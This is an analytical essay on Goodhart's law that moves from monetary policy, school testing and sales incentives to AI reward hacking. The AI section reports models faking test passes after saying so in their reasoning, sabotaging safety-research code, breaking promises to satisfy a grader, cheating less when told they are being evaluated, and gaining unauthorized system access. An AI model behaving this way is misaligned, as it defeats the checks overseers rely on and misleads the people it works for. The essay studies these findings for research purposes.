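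Goodhart's best evidence against targeting came from abroad. Equations for the demand for money failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and almost everywhere they failed worst for the measure of money that the central bank had preferred. But in *Goodhart's law* he adds that each country had tended to choose the measure with the most stable past relation to income. The optimizer's curse applies to such a choice, so the chosen measure should do worse than its past record suggests even if nobody acts on it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, similarly argues that the past stability was partly a historical accident, because economists had searched for definitions of money that fitted. Such luck would explain why the preferred measures fell furthest from their own past performance, but not why they ended up worse than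 the measures that central banks had passed over, if they did. Settling the matter would require comparing countries that deregulated without targeting money with countries that targeted money without deregulating.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a situation much like the one in 1971. A regulator overlooks some cause of the proxy because it has always been constant, and an agent then changes that cause to raise the proxy. British banks also changed such a cause, the gap between their rates, but they did it to win customers, not to raise M3. The relation can therefore break in the same way whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it.

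### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas set out a theory of the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People act partly on their expectations, which depend on policy. An equation fitted to their past behaviour therefore reflects the old policy, and it may no longer describe their behaviour once a government uses it to choose a new one.

Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation turns out as people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand. For years people expect inflation of 2%, while actual inflation wanders between 0% and 4%. An economist who plots the data will find that

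unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The government concludes from the economist's line that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%, so it announces a 6% target. Once people expect 6%, unemployment is back at 5% despite the high inflation. Unexpected inflation still has the same effect on unemployment as before. The line moved because it depended on people expecting 2% inflation, much as the Bank's equation depended on a constant gap between interest rates.

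Goodhart writes that his law contains the core of Lucas's critique, which is that people change their behaviour when the method of control changes. But the British banks did not have to anticipate anything in 1971. The government had removed a rule, and they did what the rule had prevented. Overdrafts are a better British example of expectations changing behaviour. Companies could arrange overdrafts in advance and draw on them whenever they liked, and Goodhart notes that they did so sooner when they saw tighter controls coming, which increased lending.

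Economists test the critique by looking for an equation that stays the same while policy changes. If a central bank starts setting interest rates quite differently and the equation for spending keeps its old coefficients, people's reactions to policy cannot have mattered much for that equation. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the papers that cited Lucas and reported that almost none contained evidence that his critique held for real data.

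Jesper Lindé replied in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) that such tests have little power. He simulated an economy in which the critique was true and its effects were large, and found that the standard test usually missed it in samples as short as those economists have. To see how this can happen, suppose a change of policy moves a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6, and economists estimate it before and after with a standard error of 0.1 each time. A conventional test will detect the change only about 11% of the time. If the coefficient doubled to 1.0, the test would detect the change about 94% of the time.

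In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Glenn Rudebusch gave another reason why the equations stayed stable. Past changes in American monetary policy were modest, and changes of that size barely move the coefficients in plausible models where people look ahead. The tests are therefore evidence against the idea that any policy change breaks old relations, but they provide little evidence about drastic changes, for which a government most needs the warning.

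### When people respond to a published formula

A bank that uses a formula fitted to past borrowers to decide on loans is in the same position as Lucas's government, because new borrowers can change the facts the formula uses. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. Hennessy and Goodhart work out how wrong the formula's predictions will be.

In their simplest case, the formula gives a weight β to some fact about a person, and overstating the fact by an amount *a* costs that person c·a²/2. The person wants the highest prediction net of this cost, and so chooses *a* to maximize

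β·a − c·a²/2

The best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the prediction by β²/c. With a weight of 3 and a cost parameter of 1, everyone overstates by 3 units, which raises each prediction by 9 points at a cost to each person equivalent to 4.5. The statistician can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 9 points from each. People will still overstate, because anyone who stopped would now look 9 points worse than they are, so everyone bears the cost of overstating and no one gains from it.

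If the cost depends on the percentage by which people overstate, those with more to report also exaggerate more, and the statistician has to reduce the weight itself. If clean data give a weight of 0.75 and c is again 1, the right weight to publish is 0.5. People then overstate by 50%, and 0.5 times 1.5 gives the original 0.75. Hennessy and Goodhart generalize this into a procedure in which the statistician works out how people would respond to each candidate formula, alters the old data accordingly, and chooses the formula that predicts best on the altered data. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe the aim as making machine learning robust to Lucas's critique.

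The procedure requires knowing what manipulation costs. Statisticians normally test a formula on past cases that they held back when fitting it, but Hennessy and Goodhart note that this test fails to detect the bias, because the people in the held-back cases had no formula to respond to either.

The difficulty of manipulating an indicator also differs from person to person. If one borrower can tidy up their accounts easily and another cannot, the first will look safer even when both are equally likely to repay, and no uniform correction can fix this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, therefore estimate from data how hard manipulation is for different people. In a field experiment in Kenya, their decision rules did better than standard ones when people could manipulate their behaviour.

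*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) considers borrowers who can either leave a figure that lenders use to predict default alone or raise it by a fixed amount. Borrowers with poor scores have more reason to raise it, because a better score cuts their interest rate by more, so manipulation narrows the apparent gap between safe and risky borrowers. If the figure is a strong enough predictor in clean data, the lender may do best to exaggerate its weight, which tempts nearly everyone to manipulate. Once everybody has added the same amount, the lender can subtract it, and the figure predicts default as well as if nobody had manipulated. If the cost of manipulation instead rises smoothly, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, exaggerating the weight no longer benefits the lender.

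These corrections don't distinguish changes in behaviour that do some good from those that don't. A borrower who pays off debts to score better on the lender's formula becomes safer to lend to, while one who moves debts to an account the lender cannot see does not. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt call the first change improvement and the second gaming. Past data may support the same formula in both cases. They proved that anyone who can design a formula that encourages improvement can also solve a hard problem of causal inference, so a lender who wants such a formula must find out what causes people to repay.

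A prediction can also change the outcome without any manipulation. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher charges add 0.4 percentage points of defaults for each point predicted. If the model predicts 5%, then 7% of borrowers default. After retraining, it predicts 7% and 7.8% default, and with further rounds both figures approach 8.3%. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this effect and proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, it converges if each predicted point adds less than one point of defaults. The final model is accurate, but two-thirds more borrowers default than would have at the lowest rate, and a developer who checks only accuracy will miss this harm.

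*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster who foresees that a decision maker will react to the forecast. If the forecaster knows exactly what the response will be, the best forecast fully accounts for it, which in this example means announcing 8.3% at once. If the response is uncertain, the forecaster has to trade bias against variance, so an accurate forecaster may rationally publish a biased forecast.

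### When a model responds to its reward

All these cases are very similar to the institutional ones, because the agents are still people or firms and only the regulator's job has passed to software. The same questions apply to a lender's formula and a ministry's league table, including what people know, how much effort or money manipulation takes, and whether their response serves the goal. Training an AI system is different because the software is the agent.

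Lucas's mechanism needs agents who form expectations about policy and act on them, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not require such expectations. A school can change its timetable on the day the ministry announces a new test, whereas a model with no information about its reward can change only after the reward has scored some of its answers.

Yet the result can be identical. Suppose some feature of a model's answers, such as how confident they sound, is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the reward model gives it a weight of β because confident answers in its training data tended to be correct. Shifting the average confidence by *a* produces a KL divergence of *a*²/2. If the developer subtracts c times the KL divergence from the reward, the best shift maximizes β·*a* − c·*a*²/2. Hennessy and Goodhart's manipulators maximize the same expression, and the solution in both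 cases is *a* = β/c. If the added confidence does nothing for correctness, the reward is too high by β²/c. An algorithm that adjusts the model in small steps can reach the same solution as a borrower who works it out from the formula.

Training therefore shares the causal structure of the institutional cases, and that structure does not depend on expectations. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example had already made this likely, since wind has no expectations. The British case applies to training better than Lucas's theory does, because the Bank's equation failed when something that had been constant in the data began to vary. A reward model fitted to answers that all sounded about equally confident would be vulnerable to the same failure once confidence began to vary, and held-out comparisons from the same data would not reveal it.

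The remedies carry over less well from lending to machine learning. A developer chooses the penalty and so knows the cost parameter exactly, whereas a lender has to estimate it. But Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest correction subtracts the same amount from every prediction, which makes a lender's forecasts more accurate but doesn't help a developer get better answers, because their ranking stays the same. The developer has to find out which features make an answer correct and which merely accompany correctness. Miller and colleagues found the same causal problem behind the lender's formula. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi still list causality among the central questions in formalizing the law.

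A model would be much more like the people in Lucas's argument if it could work out how its grader scores answers and adjusted before receiving any reward. A developer could test for this by telling a trained model about a new scoring rule and checking whether its answers change without further training.

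## Agents with aims of their own: gaming by people and reward hacking by AI

A teacher who alters pupils' answers knows what the test is for and that altering the answers undermines it. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's exploits the proxy. A language model that passes a test without doing the task can look much the same from outside, but the comparison only partly holds if the model has no aims, or only aims that its developers share.

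### Where the agent's interest comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish adversarial cases by whether the regulator gave the agent a reason to care about the proxy. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator offers no incentive, but the agent has a different goal and knows which measure the regulator will select on.

Suppose a ministry buys the reading programmes that score highest in a trial, and each score is the programme's quality plus an error X that averages zero. A publisher knows which of its drafts the trial will overrate, and gives each draft an index equal to X times the difference between its profit and the average draft's profit. Across all drafts the index has no correlation with profit, because a draft with below-average profit and a large negative error also gets a high index. But the ministry rejects most drafts with negative errors, and this selection makes the index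 useful to the publisher as a guide to profit among the drafts the ministry buys. The correlation among those drafts is about 0.93 if quality, error and profit are independent and normal, quality and error have equal variances, and the ministry buys the top 1%. Manheim and Garrabrant name this pattern after Campbell's law.

In a cobra effect, the incentive itself creates the agent's interest in the proxy. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people who previously had no reason to breed cobras began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's measure. In the normal version, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked, such as the number of snakes in captivity. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects which cases are measured, as when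 a school paid a bonus for its average mark turns away weak readers.

### Why a weak bonus can be best

An incentive can do damage even if the agent never cheats. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is pay for test results.

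Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on reading skills that the test covers and t₂ hours on others, such as discussing books. The ministry pays a bonus of α for each hour's worth of improvement in marks. The teacher enjoys both kinds of teaching, values each hour at 6, and finds each extra hour more tiring than the last. The teacher's payoff is

α·t₁ + 6·(t₁ + t₂) − (t₁² + t₂² + t₁·t₂)/2

The t₁·t₂ term links the tasks, because more hours on one make an hour on the other more tiring. The payoff is highest when slightly more of either task would add nothing, which requires

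α + 6 = t₁ + t₂/2 and 6 = t₂ + t₁/2

The solution is t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3. Without a bonus, the teacher gives four hours to each task. With a bonus of α = 3, the teacher gives eight hours to tested skills and two to untested ones. Marks rise, and the children do read better in the ways the test covers.

To find the best bonus, let an hour of tested work be worth v₁ to the children and an hour of untested work v₂. A slightly higher bonus adds two hours of tested work for every hour of untested work it removes. At the margin, each added hour brings v₁ but costs the teacher α in effort, while giving up an untested hour saves the teacher nothing. The best bonus therefore makes 2(v₁ − α) equal to v₂:

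α = v₁ − v₂/2

The bonus should be v₁ if only tested skills matter, half that if tested and untested work are worth the same, and zero if an hour of untested work is worth twice as much as an hour of tested work. Noise in the marks lowers it further if the teacher dislikes risk.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered an employee who is happy to work a certain number of hours and doesn't care how they are divided between tasks. Even the smallest bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary is best, even when the other task is measured perfectly. Another of their remedies is to give the measurable tasks to one employee, who earns a bonus, and the rest to another, who earns a salary.

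The teacher still does some work that the test doesn't measure, out of enjoyment. Nothing comparable restrains the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so every ignored feature ends at its minimum. The nearest equivalent in AI training is a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its earlier behaviour, whether or not the reward covers that behaviour.

### Score inflation in Kentucky and Texas

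Researchers can estimate how much of a rise in marks is real when pupils also sit a test with no consequences for their school. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing at Harvard, calls a rise in marks that exceeds the rise in learning score inflation. In *The Testing Charade* (2017) he distinguishes three sources of it:

- Reallocation moves teaching time towards what the test covers, as in the multitask model. It can produce real learning, and it inflates marks only if the neglected material also matters to the people who rely on them.
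- Coaching exploits incidental features of the test. If questions on right-angled triangles always use sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13, pupils can memorize the two ratios and never learn Pythagoras' theorem.
- Cheating falsifies the result. In Atlanta, state investigators concluded in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals at 44 schools had taken part in cheating, some of them by correcting pupils' answer sheets.

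Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992. Schools that improved enough earned cash rewards, and those that declined risked sanctions. Koretz and Sheila Barron, in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), compared the test's results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. The gains below are in standard deviations.

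| Subject and period | State test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade, 1992–94 | 0.76 | about 0 |
| Mathematics, fourth grade, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics, and none of the gain in reading, appeared on the national test. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in Texas in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Fourth-graders' reading gains between 1994 and 1998 were roughly two to four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, depending on the ethnic group. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was closing fast on the state test but had widened slightly on NAEP.

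A large and lasting difference in gains between the two tests is hard to explain by differences in what they measure, because Kentucky had modelled its test partly on NAEP. Pupils may make less effort on a test that doesn't count, but this would hide an improvement only if their effort kept falling from year to year.

A 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues addressed the problem more directly. After a school district replaced its mathematics test, third-graders' average score promptly dropped by about half a school year and recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, and the average on that test had fallen by about half a school year. Much of the recovery was therefore specific to the new test.

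These figures are good evidence of lost gains, but not of a reversal or net harm. Kentucky's pupils did no worse on NAEP than before, apart from a negligible dip in reading. Comparing averages also cannot separate the three sources. A school that dropped poetry could show the same gap between the two tests as a school that cheated by correcting pupils' answer sheets.

### Whether reward hacking is gaming

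In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race. On average it scored about 20% higher than human players. Trial and error had reinforced whatever behavior scored well, and the program had no concept of a race or a score.

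A language model's behavior in a coding task can look more deliberate. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a statement that the model cannot solve the problem and will instead produce something that passes the tests. The model then does so.

| | Boat program | Teacher who alters answers | Language model that fakes a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
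| Raises the proxy without serving the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Has a concept of the measure | no | yes | often |
| Might stop on learning of an inspection | no | yes | in some models |
| Has an aim the regulator doesn't share | no | yes | disputed |

All three cases fit the definition of reward hacking or its human equivalent. Gaming also requires that the agent raise the proxy on purpose, which excludes the boat and may exclude the language model. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning.

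An agent can hack its reward without seeking it, as the boat did. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example if it considers faking a pass but solves the task properly because it expects the grader to notice. Such a model resembles a teacher who leaves the answer sheets alone only because an inspector is in the room. An ordinary test of behaviour would not distinguish that teacher from an honest one.

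### How often models take the shortcut

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 had hacked in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at one set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in 39 of 128 attempts (30%). METR suspected that the rate was higher there because the model could see the whole scoring function. When METR asked o3 ten times about one such solution, o3 answered each time that the solution did not follow the user's intentions. This shows that o3 could recognize a hack when asked about it, but not that it had considered the user's intentions while working.

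Rates now differ greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety firm. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. The test counts several kinds of conduct, including that of an agent that had to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. That may be closer to carelessness than to gaming, so the rates don't measure how often models have bad aims.

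In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents about reward hacks and then trained it on real coding tasks with known flaws. Once the model had learned to exploit the flaws, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. In 12% of attempts at one task, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

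The last result is hard to explain if training only strengthens particular actions, as it did with the boat. The same hacks earned the same reward in both versions, yet their wider effect depended on whether the instructions had permitted them. But the researchers had given the model knowledge of hacks beforehand, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary training.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

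If a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader wants, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour before it receives any new reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

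The opposing preference is essential because a model may otherwise assume that two authorities agree. In early trials, the documents described only one authority at a time. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users could likewise copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

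To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often, while choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

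Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

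Training in reward hacking also made models follow the grader more. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't always.

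The variety of the training tasks may explain part of the difference. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut, a particular shortcut earns reward in only one of them, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is, the more diversity this takes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across tasks.

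Developers usually correct a narrow shortcut by training on more varied tasks. Adding levels where the coin is not on the right would teach a game-playing program to look for the coin. The same levels would not correct a model that follows the grader if the grader rewards the intended behaviour on every level.

### What it would take for "adversarial" to apply literally

A model would be an adversary in the same sense as the teacher if

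- it represented the measure or the grader, and not just actions that had earned reward;
- its conduct depended on that representation, so that new information about the grader could change it without new rewards;
- it had an aim that conflicted with the developer's, and pursued that aim in different situations.

There is good evidence that some models represent their graders. The early and late o3 versions mentioned graders in about 30% of their written reasoning on tests for reward-seeking. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what causes an action, but Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic that suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

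The o3 results support the claim that conduct depends on this representation, at least in those versions. A smaller experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) also suggests this. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the sentence may have reminded the model of good conduct as well as warning it of a check. A warning to a teacher could have both effects too.

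Whether models have conflicting aims is much less certain. Meinke argues that leading models now commonly seek reward, and cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so in Meinke's view the models derived it from a general pursuit of high scores. If so, they were pursuing a score by new means, which is much of what we mean when we say that a person has an aim.

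Other evidence can be explained without supposing that the models have aims of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which the company's own models gained unauthorized access to computer systems partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Such single-mindedness is dangerous, but the aim came from the people who assigned the task. Behaviour that looks like evasion can also arise without any wish to evade. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that if developers penalize the hacks a monitor detects, training can strengthen the ones it misses. Selection alone would produce that result, just as it produced careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

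Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes make the disagreement more precise. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake fits the cobra effect, because training has added the measure to the model's existing aims. A model that earns approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself, fits adversarial misalignment. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish the two, since both models do what they think the grader rewards while it is monitoring them. They should differ once the grader has no power over them, because the second model would be free to pursue its other aim, while the first would have lost what it was pursuing.

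## How gaming grows with incentives in organizations

A regulator deciding how much money or prestige to attach to a measure needs to know how much more gaming each increase will bring, and whether performance on the real goal will keep improving. A simple economic model answers the question about the goal. Field studies of teachers, salespeople and executives mostly address the question about gaming, and experiments on lying seem at first to contradict those studies.

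### Baker's model

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion, which is roughly how far they reward the wrong activities, and their risk, which is how much they depend on luck. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a version in which the employee does not mind risk, so only distortion matters.

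Like the teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employee can put effort into several activities. Let *a* be the list of efforts, *f* the list of what a unit of each activity adds to the value the employer cares about, and *g* the list of what it adds to the measure. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives the total value, f·a, and the total measure, g·a. The employee receives a salary plus *b* times the measure, and effort costs the employee half of a·a. The employee therefore maximizes

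b(g·a) − ½(a·a)

The solution is a = bg. Effort on each activity is proportional to what it adds to the measure, whatever it adds to value. Putting this back into the totals gives

value = b(f·g)

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

Surplus, which is the value minus the cost of the employee's effort, peaks when b equals (f·g)/(g·g), falls back to zero at twice that rate, and is negative beyond it. Value rises linearly with b whenever f·g is positive.

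Suppose a salesperson can look for new customers or talk existing customers into ordering early. Each unit of either activity adds 10 to this quarter's recorded sales, but only looking for new customers adds value for the company, also 10 per unit. Then f = (10, 0), g = (10, 10), f·g = 100 and g·g = 200.

| Bonus rate b | Recorded sales | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
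| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 150 | 225 | −75 |

Half of the recorded sales are worthless at every bonus rate, so an employer who knows this can correct for it by halving the figures. As the bonus rate increases, surplus rises and then falls, because the salesperson's extra effort eventually becomes a greater burden than the extra sales are worth. An employer has to care about that burden, since people will not stay in an exhausting job unless the pay makes up for it. A pupil or a patient might reasonably care only about the value produced, which keeps rising with the bonus rate.

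If early orders cost the company 15 per unit, f·g would be −50 and value would fall from the first dollar of bonus. The model can therefore produce lost gains or net harm, but never a value that rises and then falls. Value can follow that path only if something changes as the incentive grows, such as a new form of gaming becoming worthwhile above a certain bonus.

The model also shows why a high correlation is a poor reason to choose a measure. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. Managers given a bonus for earnings will still neglect work whose benefits come later. He concludes that "alignment is more important than noise".

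### Teacher cheating in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), measured how one kind of gaming, cheating by teachers and administrators, responded when a test began to matter more. They analyzed every Chicago pupil's answers to each question on the city's standard test, for grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. The two signs seldom occur together in honest classrooms. From how often they occurred together in the data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

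A retest in 2002 supported the method. The classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading, against a city average of 14.3, and lost 16.2 points when they took another, supervised test a few weeks later. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains in reading.

In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and the whole staff of a school on probation could lose their posts. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Neither policy had a statistically significant effect on cheating across all classrooms. But in classrooms one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. Together, these increases would about double the baseline rate of 1.1% per subject test, which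 is based on a stricter definition of cheating than the 4–5% figure. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

The opportunity to cheat mattered as much as either policy. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were 0.67 percentage points more likely to cheat than those who did not. Cheating was about two-thirds less likely in classrooms that combined grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

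Jacob and Levitt regard the changes in incentives as fairly minor, partly because no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years. Their study is good evidence that cheating responds to real stakes. But it compares only the periods before and after the policies, and counting cheating classrooms does not measure whether the other pupils learned more.

### Software deals and car sales

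Gaming by salespeople is easier to measure in dollars. Software companies often pay a commission rate that rises with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* describes such a plan at a large vendor. A $250,000 deal earns 2%, or $5,000, if it is the salesperson's only deal that quarter, and 24%, or $60,000, if the salesperson has already sold more than $6 million. Salespeople there can give a 20% discount without approval. A salesperson having a very good quarter can therefore offer a hesitant customer $50,000 off to sign now and still earn $48,000, rather than wait three months, sell at full price and earn perhaps $5,000.

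Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated the cost of such deals at what appears to be the same company. The data covered almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and how much extra discount was associated with closing it at the most lucrative time. The distortion cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

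A commenter on Kwak's post with 25 years in the industry said that managers chasing quarterly results are the main cause of these discounts. That may be true of discounts in general, but it explains less well why salespeople cut prices more in the quarters when they stood to earn more commission by doing so. Kwak raises a more serious limitation, which is that the plan may also make people work harder. If it raised sales by a tenth, the company would still be better off. Larkin's figure is a loss relative to the same deals at better prices, and nobody at the company worked under a flat commission for comparison.

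Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, reports a trial in which 294 car dealerships were randomly assigned to receive the same sales bonuses either in advance or afterwards. Dealers paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. Advance payment reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million over four months. Behavioural economists had expected it to raise sales, because people usually dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) adds that the bonuses at stake came to $66 million and that the decline came from one of two groups of car models, the one with the smaller bonus. This would make sense if dealers had concentrated on the cars where they stood to lose more.

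This trial is the most convincing evidence among the field studies that stronger pressure can damage the goal, because it was randomized and the researchers counted the sales themselves. But it compares two ways of paying a bonus, and dealers might have sold even fewer cars with no bonus.

### Executives with stock options

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The option gains value as the share price rises above the fixed price, but the holder can leave it unused if the share price falls below. *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found that companies were more likely to misreport their finances when the value of their CEO's options was more sensitive to the share price. It found no such relation for shares, long-term incentive payments, or salary and bonus.

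Harris and Bromiley (2005) counted a company as having misrepresented its finances if it had to restate its accounts because of irregularities. They analysed 919 restatements by 845 companies between 1997 and mid-2002, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2017). Claims Journal (2007) reports that misrepresentation was much more likely when options made up a large share of the CEO's pay, and also when the company was performing extremely badly for its industry.

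Options may have this effect because a CEO can gain more from a rise in the share price than they lose from an equal fall. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a CEO has options to buy shares at $100 when the share price is $125. With 1,000 options, the CEO gains $50,000 if the price rises by $50 but loses only $25,000 if it falls by $50. A CEO whose options are already worthless can't lose any more on them. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found that CEOs with more of these worthless options, and fewer shares of their own, were more likely to manipulate earnings. Manipulation may therefore depend more on how pay varies with the result than on how much money is at stake.

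These comparisons are weaker evidence than the dealership trial because no one assigns options at random, and boards may grant more of them in risky industries where accounts are harder to get right. The link can disappear when researchers compare only CEOs with similar contracts in similar circumstances. Restatements also reveal only the misreporting someone discovered. Rousseau, Kim and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on whether CEO incentives predict restatements and financial performance. They advise caution about justifying current pay by the results companies expect from it.

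### Experiments in which stakes hardly matter

If people lie whenever it pays, they should lie more when they are offered more money. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies of a simple test of this idea, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Typically, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for a higher one. The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can tell how much a group exaggerated.

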